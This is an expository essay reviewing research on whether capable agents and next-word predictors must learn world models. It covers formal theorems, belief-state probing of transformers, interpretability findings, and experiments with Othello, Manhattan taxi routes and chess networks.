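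The 2025 theorem covers only agents that never act at random and can see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, with some tradeoffs. For agents that act at random, it requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its button succeeds half the time, which is at least half the best possible rate, yet we can learn nothing about the environment from its choices.

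Cifuentes also found simpler goals that serve the same purpose. The agent chooses between getting a particular outcome once and avoiding it s times in a row. If the outcome has a probability of 20%, the chance of avoiding it is 21% for seven times in a row and 17% for eight. A perfect agent therefore chooses to avoid the outcome when s is seven and to get it when s is eight. This switch alone shows that the outcome's probability is between about 0.19 and 0.20.

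Surprisingly, the result about hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can see them. By moving at random, the agent will eventually make all the required tries without noticing, so only its first decision, the bet, matters. To bet well, it must already have the right probability. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world, and that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

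These theorems still require competence at every goal in the family. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret, which is closer to how engineers score real systems. It treats each goal as a bet between two alternatives. If the better one has a 75% chance of success and the other 25%, an agent with 5% regret chooses the worse one 7.5% of the time. When the two chances are nearly equal, a wrong bet barely raises regret, so low regret is little evidence of which way the agent bets.

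Nayebi also proved a result about memory for agents that see only part of the state. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, both at good odds. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the two histories will bet badly after at least one of them. If such pairs are common enough in the evaluation, an agent can achieve low average regret only if its memory distinguishes the two histories.

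The constant policy can succeed here too. If "yes" is the right bet in nearly every test, an agent that always bets "yes" will have low regret without representing anything. Nayebi has to exclude such evaluations by assumption, and concludes more generally that none of these theorems can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

### How much one reward requires

Most AI systems are not trained on 100,000 either-or goals. Harwood and colleagues studied the opposite case, an agent that perfectly maximises a single reward in a single environment. The reward can be almost any function of the state, as long as it is not constant. They calculated how much an observer would learn about the environment from the agent's policy.

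In their set-up, the environment has n states and m actions, and a policy is a list with one action for each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. The observer begins with a uniform prior, which means treating every possible transition function as equally likely. Exactly one policy is optimal in almost every environment. Each policy is also optimal in an equal share of environments, because swapping the labels of two actions turns an environment that favours one policy into an environment that favours another. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to one part in mⁿ, which amounts to

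log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. The transition function contains far more. Each of the 100 state-action pairs has 20 outcome probabilities that must add up to 1, so 19 of them are free, which makes 1,900 free parameters. Just recording whether each parameter is above or below some threshold would take 1,900 bits.

The 46 bits are also the length of the policy, which is a list of 20 choices among five actions. No such list could hold more, and Harwood and colleagues have shown that in an optimal policy all 46 bits are information about the environment. The amount is the same for every reward they consider and for short and long horizons, even a horizon of one step, provided that the agent might start in any state.

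This is consistent with the proof that one-step agents need no world model, because the two results measure different things. Suppose again that an agent has two buttons and wants to light a lamp, but that one button now works better than the other. If the agent is optimal and presses the left button, the left button must be the better one. That rules out half of all possible pairs of probabilities, which is one bit of information. The policy therefore shows which button is better but contains no estimate of either probability, and each could still be almost anything between 0 and 1.

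The 46 bits also depend on what the observer knew beforehand. Under a uniform prior, a policy that always presses the same button carries as much information as any other, because it shows that this button is best in all 20 states. An observer who already knew that would learn nothing from the policy. The calculation works only if the policy is exactly optimal. Harwood and colleagues leave open what an observer could learn from a policy that is merely good, or from one that uses memory or randomness.

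### Being right only about what affects reward

One reward may require only part of the transition function. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues described that part using a concept they called value equivalence. An agent that plans with a model uses it to calculate how much reward to expect after each action. Two models are value equivalent if the agent would calculate the same expected rewards with either one, however much the models differ in other ways.

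Suppose that an action can lead to three states, worth 10, 5 and 0 in future reward, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The expected value is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. A model that gives the probabilities as 0.4, 0 and 0.6 also arrives at 4. This model is badly wrong, since it treats the second state as impossible, but the error doesn't hurt the performance of an agent that pursues only this reward. If the agent gets a new goal for which only the second state is worth anything, the model will wrongly value the action at zero. As the set of goals and policies grows, fewer wrong models give the same values as the true one, until none do. This is why the theorems about many goals can recover the whole transition function, while Harwood and colleagues' theorem cannot.

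Yamin and colleagues apply a similar idea to memory. They consider an agent that might be in any of several environments and has to learn from experience which one it is in. Two environments are "control-equivalent" if the same actions are close to optimal in both, for every state and every goal the agent might have. The agent does not need to tell control-equivalent environments apart.

Good performance provably requires a world model when the environments demand different actions. Suppose two office buildings have identical junctions, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that behaves the same way at both junctions must turn the wrong way at least half the time in one of the buildings. If the agent always reaches the junction and delay isn't penalised, an average loss of less than half the penalty for a wrong turn shows that its memory distinguishes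 the buildings. It doesn't have to remember details that don't affect which turn is correct, such as the colour of the carpets.

Practical evidence suggests that a model can do better by predicting only the result needed for a decision, without modeling the rest of the world. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, studied AI agents that write machine-learning programs and must choose which to run, since a single run can take hours. Some agents use a language model to reason about how two programs would behave and predict which will perform better. Lee and colleagues instead trained a model on 5,000 pairs of programs to predict only the winner. On 12,438 other pairs, it was right 79.4% of the time, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models.

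The comparison slightly favors the direct approach, because the general-purpose models had no training on those 5,000 pairs. Before its own training, the direct model scored only 54.5%. Some of the programs in the test pairs had also appeared in training. On pairs where neither program had, the direct model's accuracy fell to 71.5%, still well ahead of the general-purpose models.

Lee and colleagues also show how predicting more can do harm. Suppose a model must choose between two programs. Each program's log contains one entry recording success and ten irrelevant entries, and the model is so crude that it has to use one probability for all eleven. The first program succeeds 80% of the time, but its irrelevant entries read "yes" only 10% of the time. The second succeeds 30% of the time, and its irrelevant entries read "yes" 90% of the time. The best fit to the whole log is about 0.16 for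 the first program and 0.85 for the second, so the model always picks the worse one. A model fitted only to the success entry would pick correctly. The example depends on the model being too crude to treat the entries separately, but every real model has limited capacity, and a narrow objective can direct that capacity to the predictions that matter.

### What this means for a narrow objective

The "general" agents of the 2025 theorem are general only in the goals they can achieve within one environment. An agent that did well at every goal in the 20-state environment would have an accurate model of those 20 states, but it might know nothing else. The theorem therefore concerns how accurate an agent's model must be and leaves open how much the model must cover. It also assumes that the agent can always go back and try again, which a robot cannot do after breaking a vase.

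The most important assumption is that the agent can already handle many different goals or many different environments. A Go program has one goal, which is to win. If it could also lose by exactly three points on request, or end the game with any pattern of stones that someone named, the reasoning behind the theorem would begin to apply to it. Winning alone doesn't guarantee that the program has a world model. It may still have learned an excellent model of the game, but showing this requires evidence about the program itself.

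The same limits apply to Silver and colleagues' kitchen robot, which is rewarded only for cleanliness, even though its environment is richer. If the robot were perfect, its policy would show the best action in each state but little about what the other actions would lead to. If it were merely good, and had only one reward and one kitchen, none of these theorems would guarantee that we could recover any part of the transition function from its behaviour.

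However, a single score can cover many goals. An agent trained only to increase the share of instructions it carries out comes close to meeting the conditions of the 2025 theorem if the instructions are varied enough and some take many steps. A forecaster scored only on accuracy comes close to meeting the conditions of the 2024 theorem if its instruments are repeatedly moved, jammed and replaced. Whether the theorems apply to a narrow objective therefore depends on the variety of cases the score covers, which developers can examine before training.

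## Why would predicting the next word require knowledge of the world?

A next-word predictor has to give every possible word a probability, while an agent that acts one step ahead only needs to identify the best action. Assigning those probabilities well can require knowledge that nobody used to produce the text.

### Predicting a coin

Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag and tosses it again and again. Half the coins in the bag are fair and half land heads 90% of the time. A predictor sees the tosses but not the coin. A fair coin gives three heads in a row with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, and a biased one with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. After three heads, the predictor's belief that the coin is biased should be

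0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) ≈ 0.85,

and its probability for heads on the next toss should be 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84. The person tossing the coin computes neither number.

A tail on the fourth toss would lower the belief to 0.54. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the predictor only has to track how many heads and tails there were. After 100 tosses there are 101 possible counts, and each leads to a different belief, even though there are only two kinds of coin. Most of those beliefs are so close to 0 or 1 that confusing them would barely worsen the predictions.

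### Histories with the same future

In computational mechanics, a theory of prediction, two histories are in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. For the coin, all sequences of three heads and one tail are in the same causal state. In *Computational Mechanics* (1999), Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved that the causal states are the smallest representation that still allows fully accurate prediction. A perfect predictor must therefore distinguish any two histories that give different probabilities for what follows.

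Even a predictor scored only on the next symbol can need to keep track of information that matters only for later symbols. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. If a predictor starts at an unknown point and sees 01, the next digit must be the random one, and the digit after that is certainly 0. If it sees 10, the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but if it is 0, the one after it is certainly 1. The two histories call for the same prediction now but different predictions a step later, so a network that treated them as the same would soon make worse predictions.

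A predictor's belief state is the set of probabilities it should give to the hidden states of a process, such as 0.85 for the biased coin. Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, only to predict the next symbol, and then looked for belief states inside them. Their main process had three hidden states and produced the letters A, B and C. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points that a perfect predictor can reach form a fractal. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, recovered this fractal from the network's 64 internal numbers. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the same method put every point at the centre of the triangle.

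The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that computed only the next-letter probabilities would show the same picture. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in this process, the belief state and those probabilities contain the same information in linear form. The 2024 study provides better evidence with another process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of this process's 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-bit probabilities poorly (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions between belief states that it did not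 need for predicting the next bit.

A transformer needs the information in the belief states to get the best score, but the theory doesn't require that information to be this easy to read. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that predicts the same bits perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the readable form comes from training.

These processes had at most five hidden states, far fewer than the world has. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five small processes running at once, with a single symbol standing for all five outputs. A joint belief about all five would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would take 5 × 2 = 10, and the network used about 10. Early in training, the networks represented the processes separately even when the processes interacted and separating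 them made predictions worse. Representing parts separately could help a network of limited size model a large world, though such a model may miss how the parts affect each other.

Balcells and colleagues tested six openly available language models rather than toy networks. Without further training, they gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing a model's belief state with an unrelated one made its predictions much worse. But the models typically predicted only about as accurately as a rule that uses the last four or so letters, so they contained better information than their predictions reflected.

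### From coins to detective novels

In a March 2023 conversation transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever gave the example of a detective about to name the criminal on the last page of a novel. He argued that a model that gets better at predicting that name must understand the plot better. The novel's author doesn't have to solve the case, because an author can choose the murderer first and then write a story to fit, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

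Language models do well on published detective stories, but this is a poor test of the argument. Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, asked models to name the culprit in such stories. According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded in 84% of them, and changing the characters' names lowered that by only about 1–3%. But the stories were old and freely available, so the model had very likely seen many of them in training, and a famous plot is still recognisable when the names change. Gupta also found that some substitutions hurt accuracy, especially widely recognised names, which would not happen if a model reasoned purely from the clues.

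Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can take more intelligence than the people who wrote it had. He imagined a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves, such as "3599, 59, 61". The writer only had to multiply, but a predictor reading from left to right is given the product first and has to factorise it. Similarly, scientists can run an experiment and copy the result into their paper, while a predictor has to work out what the experiment would show.

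That seems right, but a commenter on the post objected that a particular system may fall far short of the best possible score. Nobody knows a fast way to factorise very large numbers, so a real network predicting the factors will spread its probability over plausible digits and incur a higher loss.

Sutskever also put the argument in terms of compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, turns any predictor into a program that compresses files, and running the same predictor again recovers the text. If the predictor gave a word probability p, storing that word takes about log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for p = 1/2 and 10 bits for p = 1/1,024. The total loss, measured in bits, is therefore almost exactly the length of the compressed file, and any regularity in the text can be used to shorten it. Sutskever argued that a system that compresses data really well must extract "all the hidden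 secrets" in it. The argument is limited to very good compression because an ordinary zip program can shorten a detective novel considerably just by encoding repeated strings of letters more compactly.

### Two experiments with hidden inputs

Finzi and colleagues built small versions of the novelist's situation, in which a program produces data from facts that it then partly hides.

One experiment used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change according to a fixed rule. The rule was Rule 30, in which a cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. The program made a random row of 32 cells and applied the rule four times. A transformer was then given the starting row without its first h cells and had to predict the final row.

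With h bits missing, there are 2ʰ possible starting rows (32 when h is 5), and even a perfect predictor has a loss of about h bits per example. To reach that loss, a model has to use the first cells of the final row to rule out starting rows, then use the remaining candidates to predict later cells. The program that made the data never does this. The transformers did reach this loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if they in effect check every candidate.

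The other experiment used a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each symbol's probabilities depend only on the symbol before it. A table with eight rows, one for each preceding symbol, gives those probabilities. The program gave the network the table with h rows missing, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. The network could look up the probabilities in the rows it had, but for a missing row it had to estimate them from what had followed that row's symbol earlier in the sequence.

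When some rows were missing, the networks' final loss matched the best achievable by combining both methods. They learned to use the table first and to estimate later, although the program used only the table. When no rows or all rows were missing, one method was enough and the networks acquired less structure, by a measure that Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity.

Hiding information from a predictor can therefore make it learn more, as long as recovering that information isn't too hard. The experiments are easy to interpret because the researchers know exactly what the program computed, whereas nobody can know exactly what the people who wrote the text on the internet were thinking. For the same reason, the experiments show only that prediction can teach a network to infer missing facts, and both of these small worlds can be written in a few lines of code.

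### Why deductions come late

Suppose that one word in 1,000 requires a deduction, and that making it raises the probability of the right word from 1/32 to nearly 1. The deduction saves log₂ 32 = 5 bits on that word, but it lowers the average loss by only

5 / 1,000 = 0.005 bits per word.

Working out the murderer's name improves prediction even less. With eight equally likely suspects, solving the case reduces the total loss by 3 bits, which is less than 0.00004 bits per word over a novel of 80,000 words.

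Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *Scaling Hypothesis* compares such savings with the gains from cruder knowledge. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each, and learning how common letters and spaces are reduces this to about 5. In a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things, a model that guesses between "he" and "she" loses one bit, which is less than 0.02 bits per character over the whole sentence. Mistakes such as describing someone as dead who was alive ten sentences ago add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and argued that the last few tenths of a bit separating models from people contain most of what we think of as intelligence.

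He also gave reasons to doubt that training would ever get that far. The world might not contain enough text for a model to learn from such faint signals, or a model might use all its capacity to memorise surface facts. Later models showed that these doubts were too pessimistic.

Training follows the average loss, so it tends to find frequent patterns first. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks acquire knowledge in separate chunks, in order of how often they are needed to predict the data. It shows that this would explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow while particular abilities appear suddenly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for such sudden gains by splitting the loss into many parts. In a network learning to add three-digit numbers, this isolated the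 skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary loss curves had hidden.

An improvement that looks negligible on a chart of the loss may therefore reflect a large gain in what the model can work out.

### Can text alone teach meaning?

The best-known objection is that text contains only the form of language. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) defined meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends. They argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn that relation.

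"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and then cuts in and replaces one of them. It can manage small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't offer any useful help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

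Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another, and that a model can learn these relations from text. Sutskever gave the example of colour, where networks that had never processed an image could report that red is more like orange than like blue. He thought that visual information gradually gets into text, so a model can learn about colour without seeing, though seeing is faster.

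In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, William Merrill and colleagues (2021) studied a learner that can check whether two expressions have the same value, as it might from assertions in a text. The learner can work out which expressions mean the same if each expression keeps the same value in every context. If values change with context, as the value of "here" does, there may be no program that can do this in general.

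Why the octopus fails matters more to the question of what an objective requires than how meaning is defined. In the example, the octopus fails because it could not have learned about bears from the messages it intercepted. A sensible reply about sticks would still have been a better prediction of what the missing islander would write, so the example supports the view that prediction rewards knowledge of bears. An octopus that had tapped every cable on Earth would have come across thousands of bear attacks. The disagreement is then largely about how much of the world the text covers, and language models learn from text that covers far more than the octopus's messages did.

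Even unlimited text cannot always reveal what produced it, because many different mechanisms can produce exactly the same observations. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) build on this fact in *AI in a vat*. For example, a person who secretly swaps between two coins could produce the same statistics as a single coin with an odd internal mechanism, and predicting the tosses would never reveal which it was. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) applies this to human psychology, where many theories may fit the same noisy writing equally well. Scientists run experiments to address this problem, but a model trained on a fixed set of text cannot.

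### Places, times and events

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave place names to Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' activations. In the largest model, the probes explained about 90% of the variation in location among places worldwide, but they did much worse within New York City. Other probes could roughly predict when historical figures died and when films and books came out.

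A rough map is fairly easy to get from text. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the locations of American cities from how often newspapers mentioned them together. A successful probe also doesn't show that a model uses the information. The evidence of use is better for days of the week, which some language models represent in a circle. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) changed where a model represented a day on this circle, and this changed its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

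*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, provides similar evidence about places. The researchers asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found internal activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with activity that represented California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so the model had worked out the state on the way to the answer. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed the state and operated alongside the two-step route.

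To follow a story, a model has to update what it represents as events happen. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas trained language models to report the order of some objects after a series of swaps. Some models learned to combine the swaps into larger rearrangements until they had the final order. Others first ruled out half of the possible orders based on whether the number of swaps was odd or even, then worked out which remaining order was correct. Models that relied on this shortcut tended to generalise less well.

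What models know can also depend on how people phrased it. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but a parent's celebrity child only 33% of the time. Few people write about Mary Lee Pfeiffer except as Tom Cruise's mother, so next-word training seldom rewards a model for predicting his name from hers. A person picturing the family tree could answer either question.

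In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever himself said that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and called this a fundamental problem.

### What later training adds

Most of the language models people use are trained further after pretraining, the stage in which a model only predicts text. Developers usually train them on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. In 2023 Sutskever described this later stage as telling the model how to behave, and said that "we are not teaching it new knowledge".

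Pretraining rewards predicting likely text, which is not always true. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of a prompt that begins "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Even if a model contained the solution, giving it would be a bad prediction, because the internet doesn't contain the solution but does contain many remarks that nobody has found one. Training on questions and answers changes the kind of text the model has to predict, but it does not by itself make the model right about things that whoever wrote the answers didn't know.

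Reinforcement learning can do more, because it can reward correct answers. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone had raised a pretrained model's score on a hard mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0%. But Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that, given enough attempts at each question, the original pretrained models they tested solved at least as many problems as the versions with reinforcement learning. The extra training had mostly made these models more reliable at solving problems they could already sometimes solve. This may not hold for longer training. A system can keep learning from its own attempts, without human-written solutions, when a computer can check the answers, but it can't improve this way when nobody can judge them.

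These stages make it harder to tell what a model learned from next-word prediction alone. The Llama 2 models in Gurnee and Tegmark's study had only been pretrained, so their maps came from predicting text. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also had later training, and the Dallas experiment cannot show whether it learned to use Texas as an intermediate step during pretraining or afterward. Pretraining is more likely, since the facts involved are common in ordinary text.

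## What do models trained only on game moves learn about the game?

A board game has exact rules, so a short program can compute the true position after every move. Researchers can therefore train a network on lists of moves and compare what it learns with the true position, square by square. The world that ordinary text describes is too large to check in full.

### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known network of this kind, Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each playable square. Nothing in its input shows that the words refer to squares, or that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on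 random games, 5.17% after training on championship games, and 93% without training.

Memorising games can't explain this. Othello has four possible first moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network without any of the games that began with one of them. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so the training games probably reached some of the test positions, but the network's input contains only moves.

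They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes, small two-layer networks, misread 1.7% of squares. Probes of the same kind misread 26.2% of squares in an untrained network. An untrained network still preserves some information about the moves, so only the difference between the two error rates is evidence of learning.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this board to choose moves. They picked a disc, such as a white one on E6, and adjusted the network's internal activity in small steps until the probe read that disc as black. They had to repeat the change in each later layer because the network's processing partly undid it. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal if the disc were black. On average, 0.12 predictions per position were wrong, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The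 method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce (0.06 errors instead of 2.59), where remembered positions could not have helped the network.

Linear probes had failed to recover this board, misclassifying at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the probes' labels caused the failure. Labeling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white, raised the probe's accuracy from 75% to 99.6%.

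Coding the board as "mine" and "theirs" suits the task because the same rules then apply to both players, whereas a network that tracked black and white would have to learn every rule twice. A linear probe can't convert one code into the other, since "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. Nanda and colleagues changed the network's representation of who owned a disc by adding a fixed set of numbers to the internal activity in each layer. After this change, the network made an average of 0.10 wrong predictions per position.

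However, the internal board does not account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly with the first at which the predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, which would not happen if the network always worked out the board before the moves. This became more common towards the end, when most squares are full and any empty one is increasingly likely to be legal, so a simpler rule might be enough. Changing a disc on the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the network uses both the board and shortcuts.

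### Squares that do not matter yet

The colour of a disc in a far corner may not affect which moves are legal, so it is not obvious why training a model to predict next moves should lead it to represent the whole board.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace this to how a transformer learns. It processes a game move by move, and its predictions late in the game can draw on its internal activity at earlier moves. Training can therefore lead it to represent a disc in three ways:

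- The disc affects the legal moves now, so representing it lowers the loss on the next prediction.
- The disc will affect a later prediction, which can draw on the activity at the present move. Rofin and colleagues call this pre-caching.
- The network uses the same adjustable numbers at every move, so whatever it has learned about tracking that square in other positions also operates here.

Rofin and colleagues tested the importance of pre-caching by comparing normal training with "myopic" training, which prevents errors on later predictions from changing how the network processes earlier items. In one small task, the input was a run of random letters followed by the letters that had most often come after an "A". A network can solve this only by recording at each letter whether the previous one was an "A", which doesn't help predict the next random letter. Networks with myopic training never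 learned the task. On simple children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, although the networks still represented parts of speech and sentence structure about as well as normally trained ones.

For Othello, they trained the network normally but split each adjustment into the three parts (immediate prediction, later predictions and shared numbers) and measured how far each part moved the network towards its final representation of a square. For squares that affected the next move, the immediate prediction and the shared numbers accounted for almost all of the movement. For the other squares, the immediate prediction's contribution was indistinguishable from zero, later predictions contributed a little (between 0.55 and 3.05 on their scale), and the shared numbers contributed most (between 2.93 and 9.91). The network also represented these squares less accurately,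 especially in its deeper layers.

Training a model only to predict the next move can lead it to represent the whole board, because it must use the same weights for every position in every game. But it represents a disc more weakly if that disc doesn't yet affect the next move, and the resulting errors may stay hidden until it does.

### Two routes to the same corner

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden errors of this sort. They proved that a network has recovered all the rules of a game if, after every possible sequence, it gives a non-negligible probability to every legal next move and to no others. But a model can come close to this standard without tracking the board. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that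 always gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it contains no information about the board. Two different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills up.

Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed two tests that use longer sequences. The compression test takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two different states and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal from one but not the other. The Connect 4 program passes the compression test because it treats all sequences alike, but it misses every continuation that distinguishes two boards.

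The main experiment used the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street between them. Each training example was a list of directions between the start and end points of a real taxi ride. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that varied as if to avoid traffic, and some from random wandering. The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were possible, a probe seemed to find the taxi's current location, and the networks could usually give the shortest route between two points.

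But the new tests showed that the networks often failed to treat two routes to the same corner as leading to the same place. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by a network's directions, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' directions failed when the taxi was forced to make detours, whereas someone with an accurate map could find a new route from any corner.

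Othello networks and networks trained on logic puzzles had the same weakness. The tests are demanding because they concentrate on sequences that distinguish one state from another, so a network can do poorly on them and still predict well nearly everywhere else. The tests also depend on a cut-off, because a network gives every move at least a tiny probability and researchers must choose how low a probability counts as ruling a move out.

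*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Adam Karvonen and three others, suggests how a network can be incoherent even when the board position can be read from it. They found many separate rules in Othello-GPT that each covered a small part of the board. The network seems to have something closer to a long list of special cases than to the single procedure a programmer would write, which would flip discs in all eight directions from any square. Such a list could easily be right in almost every game and wrong for an unusual combination of discs. The network's world model would then be good in the weak sense, because the position can be read from it, but patchy in the strong sense.

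*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports a similar gap between single moves and sequences in seven language models trained on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. After training on 2 million random games, the models predicted illegal moves 8% to 17% of the time. After training on the full set, they did so less than 0.1% of the time. But when the fully trained models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rate was 3% to 6%, compared with the roughly 0.2% expected if each move had the same small risk of error. Yuan and Søgaard still count their results as evidence for a world model because the different models' internal representations closely matched each other.

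### Forcing a chess network to break the rules

Ordinary games rarely reach the positions that expose a network's errors. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for such positions in chess. They trained 24 networks, using six collections of games and four training objectives. Each network then played Black in 1,000 games that began with openings from its training data, against an opponent that always moved legally. In the strongest attack, White chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The network failed if its top choice was illegal or if it predicted that the game was over when it wasn't.

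All 24 networks failed in some games. One had ordinary next-token training on 10 million random games (a token is a unit of text, here usually the square a piece leaves or the square it reaches). This network failed in 97% of games against the strongest attack, and in 67% even against random moves. A network trained the same way on 16 million human games from the website Lichess failed in only 11% of games against random moves. This was unexpected, because Li and colleagues had found that networks learn the rules better from random data, as had Vafa and colleagues.

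Other measurements by Balogh and Jelasity give a different impression of the same two networks:

| | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in new games of the same kind | 99.86% | 99.85% |
| Failures against random moves | 67% | 11% |
| Illegal moves among those failures, as a share of all games | 9% | 5% |
| Average length of games against random moves | 107 moves | 50 moves |
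| Failures when White played the network's own preferred moves | 17% | 29% |
| Failures against the strongest attack | 97% | under 40% |

The network trained on human games played much shorter games against a random opponent, probably because it played well enough to win quickly, so it had far fewer chances to fail. Both networks made about one illegal move per 1,000 moves, estimated by dividing the share of games with an illegal move by the average game length. Most of the 67% came from failures other than illegal moves. In another 16% of games, the network trained on random play wrongly predicted that the game was over. Many of the remaining failures probably came after move 150, since no training game was longer and many of the networks broke down abruptly beyond that point.

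This breakdown may be partly due to the architecture, which makes it weaker evidence against a proper world model than it seems. The rules of chess don't change at move 151, but the networks learned a separate set of numbers for each place in the sequence, and the numbers for places beyond the longest game were never trained. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with a design that handles place differently, some networks did make legal moves after move 150, though they were slightly worse overall.

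The original evidence for training on random games is also less clear than it looks. Othello-GPT made far fewer illegal moves when it learned from random games than from championship games, but it had over a hundred times as many random games. Balogh and Jelasity used 500,000 random games and 500,000 human games. After ordinary training, their networks predicted legal moves 96.3% of the time on new random games and 96.4% of the time on new human games. With both kinds of game, larger collections produced sounder networks.

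Human games cover only some of the positions and moves that the rules allow. When the Lichess network had to continue from random openings instead of human ones, random opposing moves defeated it in 24% of games after a 20-move opening and 50% after a 60-move opening. The strongest attack defeated it in 67% and 86% of games, respectively. People also avoid most legal moves because they are bad, and next-token training does little to teach a network to distinguish a terrible move from an illegal one. Networks trained on random games represented the full set of legal moves more accurately. Random play therefore still seems better for learning all the rules, but a network trained on human games can keep making legal moves for a long time if the game stays familiar.

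Balogh and Jelasity tried to fix this with an objective that rewards spreading probability evenly over every legal move. Against weaker attacks, the resulting networks sometimes lasted nearly three times as long, though most still failed eventually.

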